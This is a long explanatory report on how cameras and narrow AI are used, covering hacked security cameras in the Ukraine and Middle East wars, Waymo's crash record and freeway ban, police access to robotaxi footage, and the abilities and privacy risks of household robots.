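In January 2024, after a Russian missile and drone attack, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that Russian intelligence had hacked two cameras on residential buildings in Kyiv. It said the hackers had changed the cameras' angles, streamed the footage to YouTube, and used it to watch air defences and to prepare and adjust strikes. IPVM's *Russian Military Used Hacked Cameras in Missile Strike on Capital, Alleges Ukraine* reports that one owner had noticed his camera moving by itself but thought little of it until he came across its footage of a missile defence battery on the messaging app Telegram.

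The Ukrainian journalist Yuri Butusov argued in 2023 that such pictures were valuable to Russia because its satellites could not watch a city constantly. Anyone who can count a battery's launches can estimate when it will have to reload. The owner's account supports the claim that somebody hacked his camera, but the claim that the video helped to aim missiles comes from the SBU, a party to the war. IPVM's report does not connect the video to any particular missile.

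The link between a camera and a strike is clearer in a Ukrainian operation. In late 2022 Team OneFist, an international group of hackers that helps Ukraine, took control of a camera on a tall building in Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Алєксєєв (2026), summarising the *Journal*'s account for a Ukrainian news site, writes that the hackers followed a helicopter on the video and discovered an air base they hadn't known about. They told the Ukrainian military, which soon struck the base and damaged aircraft and air defences. In this account, the hackers watched the video themselves and didn't need AI to find the base.

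Yossi Karadi, who heads the Israel National Cyber Directorate, said that Iranian hackers had accessed a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute of Science shortly before an Iranian missile hit the institute in June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*. NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026) points out that there is no proof the footage guided the missile. Iran could also have used the camera afterwards to see what it had hit.

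The *Journal* counted more than 250 hacked cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, some near strategic sites. NEWSru.co.il reports that the directorate confirmed this, and that specialists suspect a hostile state but have not identified the attackers. The true number may well be higher, since the farmer might never have noticed the hack if the hackers had not changed his menus.

### What Check Point observed

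Check Point, an Israeli security company, monitors servers and private network connections that it attributes to Iranian hackers. Its report *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare*, published on March 4, 2026, describes a surge of attempts to break into cameras from February 28, the first day of the war. The targets were in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus, and from the next day in parts of Lebanon. The attackers tried only cameras from two Chinese makers, Dahua and Hikvision. They looked for five known flaws, all of which had fixes. Ars Technica's *From Iran to Ukraine, everyone’s trying to hack security cameras* reports hundreds of attempts and describes the cameras as consumer-grade.

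The timing suggests a military purpose. Iran was linked to significant missile activity in the same countries. A smaller wave of attempts on Israeli and Qatari cameras had come in mid-January, when Iran closed its airspace and reportedly feared an American strike. Check Point Research concludes that the pattern is "consistent with" Iran using cameras to support missile operations, possibly in some cases before a launch, and to assess the damage afterwards.

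That caution is appropriate because other explanations also fit. Iranian hackers were probably more active in general on the first day of a war, and they would have had other reasons to spy on the countries Iran was firing at. The study covers attempted hacks, but it doesn't give the number that succeeded or link any video to a strike. The attackers also hid behind privacy services that anyone can buy, so readers have to trust Check Point's judgement about who they were. Check Point suggests that a surge of attempts could serve as an early warning of an attack, but the January wave came about six weeks before the war, too early to show when people should take shelter.

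### The Tehran cameras

The most consequential case involved tens of thousands of cameras that Iran had installed in Tehran, in response to waves of protest, to watch its own people. On February 28, 2026, an Israeli air strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that hacked street cameras had helped Israel track him. The article relies on two anonymous sources, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation. The second said that Israel had been able to access almost all of the city's traffic cameras for years.

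One camera was particularly useful because it showed where Khamenei's bodyguards parked. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Israeli intelligence compiled files on the guards' addresses, their working hours and the officials they protected. A former Israeli security official told Kang and Mednick that cameras also let officers confirm a person's identity before deciding to strike.

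The cameras were one of several sources. *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) cites Israeli officials who said they had recruited informers inside the regime and penetrated payment systems and internet hubs. They had been following the meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the past year. Berman also cites a *New York Times* report that the CIA learned when and where the final meeting would take place. The cameras may have supplied the guards' routines and some confirmation on the day, but the published accounts do not show that the strike would have failed without them.

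### How much AI added

The evidence that the cameras mattered is weak, because it comes from two anonymous sources, and the evidence about AI is weaker. Israeli officials described a classified AI platform to the *Inquirer*, and one source called it a "target production machine", according to ABC15. It took in video, intercepted calls, satellite images and informers' reports, and produced map coordinates, which a team of people then checked. No account specifies what the AI did with the video. The person briefed on the operation told Kang and Mednick that algorithms had helped provide the guards' addresses and routes to work, which might have required little more than reading number plates and looking up the owners. Israel also benefits if its enemies believe that it sees everything.

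Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer, told the *Inquirer* that AI allowed Israel to use data that was "always available but was previously impossible to process". This is the earlier argument about scarce labour, applied to spies instead of police. It is plausible, and Bruce Schneier made the same point to the Associated Press, but neither gave any measurements to support it.

The best evidence that AI has been used to sort hacked footage is *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden* (2026), an advisory by the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD. They say that at least one Russian intelligence service hacks cameras in the Netherlands, Ukraine and other European countries, and uses image recognition software to search the video for military vehicles and their cargo. In Ukraine, the Russians have used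 some of the cameras to locate soldiers and then tried to kill them. The Dutch services had seen no attacks outside Ukraine based on such footage.

Even this evidence is only a few sentences long. The Dutch services do not name the software, give its error rate or say how many of the soldiers it helped to find. The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks* reports that they found only a small number of hacked cameras on Dutch military routes, and that Moscow has repeatedly denied such operations. The Dutch services had not specified the type of camera, according to InternetUA's *Хакери з РФ стежили за постачанням зброї Україні біля баз НАТО* (2026), although British coverage called the devices doorbell cameras.

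Neither Israel nor Russia needed a publicly released, capable perception model for any of this. Israel built its own platform, and an army can train a simple detector to find lorries and tanks. A release would probably help attackers more if they can break into cameras but have no software to search the pictures. *Inside a Russian-Speaking Operator's Toolkit for Compromising Ukrainian IP Cameras* (2026), by the security firm Hunt.io, describes an operator who broke into 58 Ukrainian cameras with the help of a free, public scanning tool. Another program on the operator's server referred to users by the type of drone they flew, although Hunt.io found no proof of a link to any state or military activity. The report describes software for breaking into cameras and watching through them, but none for searching the pictures automatically.

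A released model could do that searching cheaply. Describing the video from all 58 cameras around the clock would cost about $160 a day, based on the Flash-Lite price of about $2.77 per camera per day in the earlier calculation. With an open model, no provider could cut the operator off.

### Cameras that do the analysis themselves

An intruder may not need an AI model if the camera already contains one. Cameras used to send their video to a data centre for analysis. Many now analyse it on their own chips, so they transmit descriptions along with the pictures. Matt Brown, a security researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, took apart a number plate reader and found that it broadcast each vehicle's plate, make and model. He then found more than 150 such readers streaming openly on the internet.

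With this data, an intruder looking for one car can search a short list of text instead of days of video. Some cameras also transmit faceprints, which can identify people even when the picture is grainy. Faceprints from different software generally can't be compared, so the intruder would need to make the target's faceprint with the same software, perhaps by buying the same camera. A foreign enemy could then use a system that a government built to recognise dissidents to recognise that government's officials.

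Moving analysis from the company's computers to the camera has a drawback, because an intruder who took over the camera could get both the pictures and the analysis. Makers could reduce the danger by encrypting the AI's descriptions, deleting them quickly, and not creating faceprints unless the owner needs them.

### Defences

Software updates would have fixed every flaw in the Check Point study, but only if owners installed them. Better factory settings rely less on the owner. Most makers now require a new password at first use, according to *Connected cameras* (Chatellier, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority. The summer attack on Dahua devices suggests that strong passwords would stop most break-ins of that kind. A new password would not necessarily remove an intruder who was already inside, because on 1,923 of those cameras the attacker created a hidden account that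 survives a password change.

Bans on particular makers have a weaker basis. The US Congress barred federal agencies from buying certain Dahua equipment in 2018. Check Point found that attackers tried only Dahua and Hikvision cameras, but this may be because the two brands are extremely common. IPVM cites an investigation that found their products in 74 per cent of the systems in Ukraine's public surveillance network. If other makers took over that market with equally poor passwords and updates, attackers would presumably switch to them. A ban does address the separate fear that a maker might help its own government get in. Antoniuk reports that Ukrainian government institutions and military units were still buying Dahua equipment in 2026.

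After Khamenei's death, Russia shut down parts of the camera system that protects Vladimir Putin, and turned them back on only after engineers had tried to disconnect the system from the internet, according to the Financial Times' *New AI espionage powers trigger Putin camera scare*. Disconnecting cameras makes them harder to break into, but one disloyal insider can still let an intruder in. Brown told Scientific American that cameras on closed networks often have no passwords, because their designers assume no intruder will get that far.

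The evidence that any of these defences work is mostly counts of what officials have done. Karadi said that his directorate had blocked 50 camera-hacking attempts, but not how many had succeeded. The SBU had blocked about 10,000 cameras by January 2024, and by October 2026 Ukraine had secured, turned away or blocked about 40,000, according to the *Journal*. These figures don't show how many of the cameras Russia had hacked, or whether it found others to replace them. The benefit is easier to see for a single camera. The directorate helped the Israeli farmer to secure his camera and turn it away from the border, so a hacker who got in again would no longer see the border.

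## Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas. Their crash record is the best evidence so far that narrow AI can prevent injuries, and it is far more detailed than the evidence on doorbell cameras. The cars also film every street they drive down, which makes them of interest to the police and foreign governments.

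### How the car sees and decides

Driverless cars usually combine three kinds of sensor, because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Cameras pick up colour and writing, such as a red light or a road sign, but work poorly in glare and darkness. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times the reflections, which gives accurate distances by day or night. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its image is less detailed, but it works in rain and fog and directly measures how fast something is approaching. The system Waymo introduced in 2024 has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, plus microphones to detect sirens.

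Suppose a child is walking towards the kerb between two parked cars. The software first detects the child by grouping the lidar points and camera pixels that belong together and labelling them as a pedestrian. It tracks the group to work out the child's speed and direction. It then predicts several possible paths for the next few seconds, such as stopping at the kerb or running into the road, and gives each a probability. A planner scores many possible paths for the car on safety, legality and comfort. If the child is likely enough to run into the road, the best path is one where the car slows down before the child has left the pavement. The car repeats this process many times a second. It also has a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so it mainly has to work out what is moving and what has changed.

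When the car can't interpret a scene, it can contact a person at a remote centre for more information. Waymo says that the software still does the driving. Federal crash reports don't distinguish this advice from steering a car by remote control. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) argues that regulators should close this gap.

### How many injuries the cars prevent

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. There were 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer involving cyclists. The figures include every crash that involved a Waymo, whoever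 was at fault.

The headline number is easy to reproduce. Human drivers had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 0.67, a difference of 3.10. Multiplying 3.10 by 271.3 gives 841 injury crashes avoided. The same sum for each area shows where they come from:

| Area | Million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
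| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 498 |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 128 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 109 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 58 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 49 |

San Francisco accounts for 30 per cent of the miles and 59 per cent of the benefit. Waymo's rate there is about the same as elsewhere, but the rate for human drivers is more than three times their rate in Phoenix.

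The reduction of 3.10 vehicles per million miles can't be applied to all American driving. Over the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, it would keep 9.9 million vehicles out of injury crashes, but police reports for 2022 recorded only 10.5 million vehicles in crashes of every kind, including those that hurt nobody. Waymo's taxis work in crowded city districts, where people crash often, and most American driving happens elsewhere. The analysis leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

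Cheap taxis could also put more traffic on the road. At Waymo's crash rates, its cars would have to drive about 4.6 additional miles for every mile they take over from human drivers to cancel the reduction in injury crashes, at least on the kinds of street in the analysis.

### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison depends mainly on the human benchmark, since Waymo's own low crash rate is not disputed. Waymo starts with police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It then raises the human injury rate, because a federal study estimated that 32 per cent of injury crashes never reach the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo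 does not make this correction to the estimate for serious injuries.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The most recent paper, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers the first 56.7 million miles. It divides crashes into eleven types and finds the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer data have the same pattern. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes of this kind over Waymo's distance, and Waymo had 15. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48 per cent and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

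The most useful check on Waymo's figures is a study by Teoh and colleagues, who work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps involving driverless cars to the federal government, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 per cent of the crashes met that test, even counting doubtful cases. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89).

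The two analyses give similar results for injuries overall but differ on San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers there have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap. Much of the rest is probably due to geography, because the institute averaged over the whole urban area, including the suburbs. The institute's stricter definition also lowers the rate for Waymo's own cars, to 0.31. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is therefore 76 per cent below the human rate on the institute's method and 90 per cent below it on Waymo's. For crashes of all severities, the institute's method gives a reduction of only 35 per cent. Waymo compares taxis downtown with other cars downtown, which seems right, but its result then depends on a model of how risk varies from street to street.

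The institute's study made its own judgements, but it relied on mileage published by Waymo and crash descriptions written by Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives a reason to be wary of such descriptions. Jang had a language model read companies' reports on driverless crashes and decide which vehicle had struck the other. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which data on the point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. Its answers tended to follow the company's account, even when it was instructed to consider only the geometry. Human readers may be harder to sway, and Teoh and colleagues required at least two of their three readers to agree on each case.

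### Empty cars, new cars and deaths

A driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside who could be injured. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes in the institute's study. Jang looked at all driverless operators together. Among the more severe crashes, somebody was injured in 66 per cent of those involving human drivers, 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars, and 44 per cent of those in which the driverless car had a passenger. Empty cars thus explain about 42 per cent of the difference between human drivers and driverless cars in how often a crash leads to an injury.

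This doesn't undo the main result, which concerns how often the cars crash. Waymo also points to crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, since airbags inflate whether or not anybody is in the car. These were down 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes. An empty car also has no driver to injure, which is arguably a real benefit to the public.

Waymo's cars are new and well maintained, but their age explains very little of their lower rate of injury claims. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million miles with those for human drivers. Waymo's claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower than those for drivers of cars of all ages, and 90 per cent lower than those for drivers of recent models. The human average also includes drunk drivers, and no comparable study covers only sober and attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles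 they drive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare robots either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive, but treat these as separate questions.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in their period, but average human drivers would probably have had only one in the same distance, and about six in 271 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. It has had about three crashes in that combined category, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent. At least one fatal crash is known to have involved a Waymo. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo,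 and a person in another car died.

### Closed lanes, police officers and school buses

Waymo's cars began taking passengers onto freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. The safety analysis covers only ordinary streets, so it cannot show whether the cars are safe on freeways. In November 2026, California decided that they were not safe there.

On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and a video of it spread widely. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department as calling the cars an "imminent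 hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions.

The department was especially concerned that the problem had come back. Similar incidents had occurred on May 18, and Waymo had paused freeway trips in several cities that month to improve how its cars handled roadworks. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must now provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also stopped using freeways in its other markets, which had included Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

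About a week after the ban, Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled them to. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet. These recalls are software updates, so no car has to visit a garage. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo was still developing the update for closed lanes, while one account said the other update was already installed.

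An earlier recall suggests that such updates don't always work. Waymo's taxis had been driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo finished installing a correction on November 17, 2025, and filed a recall that December, in which it reported no collisions. On November 6, 2026, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents known to the regulator had happened after Waymo finished installing the correction.

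These failures may come more from poor understanding than from poor vision. Modern software can easily detect a traffic cone, but the car also has to infer that a row of cones overrides the lane on its map, or that a patrol car weaving slowly across a freeway means everyone should stay behind it. People work out such things from general knowledge, which narrow AI mostly lacks. A maker can add training examples for each known case, but the school buses show that a car can still fail on that case afterwards.

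A driverless taxi's crash rate is an incomplete measure of its safety. A car that passes a stopped school bus a hundred times without hitting a child adds nothing to the injury figures. Waymo's cars also all run much the same software, so a fault in one is probably present in thousands, whereas a bad human driver is a danger in only one place at a time.

The shared software also made it possible to end the danger quickly. California changed one permit, and every driverless Waymo left the state's freeways. Waymo then withdrew the rest of its fleet from freeways without waiting for other states to act. It could do this because it owns and runs the taxis and passengers never possess the AI, whereas nobody could have done the same with driving software released as open weights.

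Earlier in 2026, California changed its rules to let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, Sierra Daily News reports. Cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. This should help firefighters, who have complained for years about robotaxis getting in their way. It also lets officials keep a large fleet's cameras away from whatever is happening in the area. The law requires closures to respond to a public safety problem, which limits when officials can keep those cameras out.

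### A fleet of cameras

The 4,488 recalled cars have more than 58,000 cameras between them, counting only 13 per car, the number in the newer system. The older Jaguars have more. Flock has about 120,000 plate readers, but they are fixed in place. A taxi might pass the same house several times a day or not for a week, so its coverage is patchy, but it reaches side streets where no police department would pay for a camera. Waymo also has cameras inside the cabin, and says the microphones there are on only when a rider is talking to its support staff.

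In 2022 Vice published a San Francisco police training document which told officers that driverless cars record their surroundings continuously and could provide leads. In 2023 Bloomberg found nine search warrants for Waymo footage in court records from San Francisco and the Arizona county that includes Phoenix. In one case, detectives investigating the murder of an Uber driver saw on security video that Waymos had passed at about the right time, and asked for their recordings. The count of nine covers only two places and is several years old, so the total today is surely higher. In 2025 the Los Angeles police published a Waymo's video of a hit-and-run to appeal for witnesses.

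Waymo's stated policy is to give police nothing without a valid legal request, usually a warrant, a subpoena or a court order. It says it reviews each request and will narrow or refuse one that is too broad. Ring's policy is stricter in one respect, because it requires a warrant for video. A judge has to approve a warrant, whereas police or prosecutors can often issue a subpoena without a judge's approval. Waymo also doesn't say in its statement when it deletes its recordings, which matters because police can only use a warrant to get video that still exists.

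For now, passers-by are protected mainly because police need a place, a time and some reason to think a Waymo was there before they can ask for video, and cannot search the fleet themselves as they can search Flock. Cost would be little obstacle to making the fleet searchable. Describing the view from one camera on each of the 4,488 cars around the clock would cost about $12,400 a day at the Flash-Lite price used earlier. The cars' own software already labels vehicles and pedestrians in order to avoid them, and an index of those labels would let somebody look up where a grey Dodge had been that night. The courts would have to decide whether such an index was lawful, but Waymo can avoid the problem by not building one and by deleting video it no longer needs for safety.

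### Foreign cars as sensors

Governments worry more about cameras on cars when the company responsible for them is foreign. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule banning the import and sale of connected passenger cars, meaning those that exchange data with the outside world, if they use certain Chinese or Russian software. The ban starts with the 2027 model year and extends to communications hardware for 2030 models. The department argued that an adversary could use such cars to collect information about Americans and important sites, or could interfere with the cars remotely.

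The rule focuses on the parts that send data out and the software that drives the car. It does not ban Chinese cameras or lidars as such. This is sensible if the fear is spying, since a camera that cannot transmit is of little use to a foreign intelligence service. Cars are also hard to sort by nationality. For example, Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese company Geely, builds Waymo's newest taxi, and Waymo installs its own driving system in the United States.

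China had acted on the same worry about American cars four years earlier. In March 2021 its military barred Teslas from its compounds because of their cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, answered that the company would be shut down if it ever used its cars to spy. In summer 2022 the police in Beidaihe, the seaside resort where China's leaders hold a private meeting each year, told Reuters that Teslas would have to stay out of the district for at least two months.

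Chinese rules from 2021 apply across car brands. They classify information about traffic and people around military zones and government offices as important data, along with video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates. Companies must keep this data in China unless they pass a security assessment. Tesla built a data centre there that year. In 2024 a Chinese industry association found that several Tesla models met the data security requirements, and some local authorities then lifted their restrictions.

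Neither government has had to prove in public that a car was used for spying, so these measures are evidence of what officials fear, not of what has happened. The fears are plausible, since Israel reportedly learned where a few bodyguards parked from Tehran's traffic cameras. Each government has also been more willing to restrict the other's cars than to limit what its own police can obtain from domestic ones. If data stays in the country where it was collected, a foreign state can no longer simply order its own company to hand it over. But this does not prevent hacking, and a single data centre holding video from every car in the country would be a more valuable target than any one doorbell camera.

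## Household robots

Unlike a driverless car, which avoids contact with objects, a household robot has to lift a glass without breaking it, open a drawer and put a shirt away. It therefore needs both good perception and a way to turn what it perceives into hand movements. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, which don't need hands, already make up a $10 billion market, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. But hands are necessary for the two jobs that people most want a robot to take over, folding laundry and cleaning the kitchen.

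### How a request becomes a movement

Many of the new robots run on vision-language-action models. These are related to the vision-language models that search home security video, but they produce robot commands instead of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the commands as a special type of language for steering movement.

Suppose someone asks a robot to put the blue cup in the sink. Speech software turns the request into text. A model divides each camera image into small patches, converts the patches and words into lists of numbers, and uses these to calculate the hand's next movement. Google's RT-2, an early model from 2023, divided the range of each kind of movement into 256 steps and picked one step for each, much as a chatbot picks its next word. If the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way, each step would be about 0.8 millimetres. The robot then made the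 move, took another picture and repeated the process.

Choosing one small move at a time is slow. π0, a 2024 model from the company Physical Intelligence, plans 50 movements at once, enough for about a second. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them in ten rounds until they describe a smooth motion. Ordinary control software then carries out that motion through the motors. Its successor, π0.5, first produces a short instruction such as "pick up the cup", then calculates the movements for that step alone.

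Engineers train such a model on pictures and text from the web, from which it learns what a cup is, and on recordings of people operating robots, from which it learns how to move. They hope the model will apply its general knowledge to movement, so that a robot that has learned to pick up red pencils, for example, can pick up blue ones without new recordings. The web has many pictures of cups but almost no record of the joint movements needed to lift one. Robot companies have to collect that data themselves, which is one reason they want to put robots in people's homes before the robots work well.

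### Why a home is harder than a factory

Amazon's Vulcan arm stows items as different as books and bags of sweets, at close to human speed. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots of this kind succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. But warehouses are arranged to make the work much easier. Items are brought to the arm, people are kept out of its way, and a worker steps in when it can't handle something. Families won't reorganise their homes around a robot, so a household robot would have to handle new pans and avoid toys left on the stairs.

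Handling objects also requires more precision than moving around. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Small failure rates also add up over a long job. If a robot gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and one failure ruins the job, it will finish a ten-step job only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). At 99 per cent per step, it will finish about 90 per cent of the time. Trying again can fix some failures, such as a dropped sock, but not a broken glass.

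### Demonstrations and independent tests

Rivière and Denain reviewed six household tasks in February 2026. Most of their evidence came from the companies' own videos and figures:

| Task | Best demonstration | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 95 per cent success on T-shirts and shorts, 75 per cent on harder items such as jeans | A commercial service for a household's full range of clothes |
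| Tidying a bedroom | Putting things away and making beds in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Loading a dishwasher; wiping counters | One robot that does the whole job |
| Taking out the trash | Carrying a bag out of a building, using the lift | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it |
| Watering plants | Pouring from a watering can | Accuracy, since water went on leaves and the floor |
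| Cooking | A sandwich, an omelette, meat that people had already cut up | A pasta dish or a salad |

The robot with the best record in real use has a very narrow job. DYNA Robotics' machine folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99 per cent were folded well enough to accept. A family's laundry varies more in shape than towels do.

Robots have had much lower success rates in tests of unfamiliar tasks. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a test with real robots and cheap equipment, included eight tasks outside the conditions of the robot's training. The robot succeeded in 32 of 120 attempts, or 27 per cent. It put bread on a plate 73 per cent of the time and folded a towel 47 per cent of the time, but it pressed a button the requested number of times in only 7 per cent of attempts. Counting is easy for software, so the robot probably had trouble remembering what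 its arm had already done.

*Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 in simulation. On two tasks from its training, the model took meat off a grill every time and closed a jar 87 per cent of the time. On tasks it had not trained on, it averaged 24 per cent. It sometimes managed to close a microwave, but it failed at turning on an oven and closing a laptop. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model from Physical Intelligence as a generalist with "emergent capabilities", so the best current robots may do better. They would have to do several times better on unfamiliar tasks before anyone could leave them to do the dishes unsupervised.

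### What customers get

The best-known household humanoid is NEO, made by 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment. 1X has started full production at a factory in California and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

1X says on its product page, *NEO*, that early owners of the robot will get "basic autonomy". For a chore that NEO can't do, the owner books a time for a 1X employee to guide it remotely. 1X presents this as a way for the robot to learn while getting the job done. Notebookcheck reported that the company had not specified which chores NEO would do by itself at launch. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO did none of the tasks autonomously when *The Wall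 Street Journal* tried it. A later 1X video showed the robot's hands screwing in a light bulb and picking grapes, but *Wired* learned that engineers had preprogrammed some of the movements or controlled them live, according to 钟 (2026) in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*.

In San Francisco, customers can hire a robot instead of buying one. Tau Robotics began sending humanoid cleaners to homes in the summer of 2026 for $30 an hour. After about a month, they had cleaned more than 50 homes, according to Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026). Technicians in virtual reality goggles look through the robot's cameras and direct most of the work. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, said in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot "doesn't know where to vacuum". His co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl later said it could vacuum and mop without human help.

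Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises one of the few independent tests of the service, in which a reporter from *MIT Technology Review* booked a cleaning without at first saying that she was a journalist. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

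A larger trial has started in China. The state-run Global Times reports that the first 100 SeeLight S1 robots have gone into household testing (Shen and Du, 2026, *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*). One of them served bread and reheated chicken in under eight minutes, though this was in a model apartment.

The most useful figure for a buyer would be how often a person has to take over from the software, but none of these accounts includes it. Without it, nobody outside the companies can tell a robot that needs help once a week from one that a person operates the whole time.

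### Who would benefit

A robot's slowness matters less at home than at work. If it takes half an hour to fold the laundry, it still saves its owner time, provided nobody has to watch it. This would be a convenience for most people, but even a clumsy robot could spare someone who can't lift a spoon or pick up a dropped phone from having to ask another person for help all day.

The trials with disabled people are encouraging but small. Amal Nanavati and colleagues at the University of Washington reported in 2025 on a robot arm that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. Six people with motor impairments used it to eat in places such as a cafeteria and an office, and one person used it at home for five days. It picked up about 80 per cent of bites at the first attempt. In another study, Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic, spent a week at home operating a wheeled robot with a device that tracked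 his head movements. Because Evans controlled the robot himself, it helped him without being autonomous and without a stranger looking through its cameras.

Larger trials with older people have mostly tested robots that keep them company. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Some received Paro, a robotic seal that responds to touch and sound, some received the same seal with its robotics switched off, and the rest received their usual care. The working seal held residents' attention better than the inactive one. Researchers who scored video recordings also found less agitation with the working seal than with usual care, but a standard questionnaire showed no difference. The trial provides little evidence about whether a robot that can fetch and carry would let someone live at home for longer, the benefit families and governments most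 hope for.

### Cameras that move through the house

A household robot's camera can record more than a doorbell's, because the robot goes into bedrooms and bathrooms and passes papers left on tables. The best-known leak of such pictures, which involved no hacking, came from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* obtained 15 screenshots, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the pictures to Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and contract workers in Venezuela had posted them in private groups on social media. iRobot said the people in the homes were employees or paid testers who had agreed to the recording. Several testers later told the magazine they felt misled, because they hadn't expected people to look at the pictures.

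The new humanoids need the same kind of data. Tau uses video from customers' homes to train its models. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told CBS News that the cameras could capture things such as receipts and bills. Koch replied that Tau had "full control" over its data because it had built the cameras, network and computers itself. That means fewer companies handle the video, but Tau's own technicians still see it.

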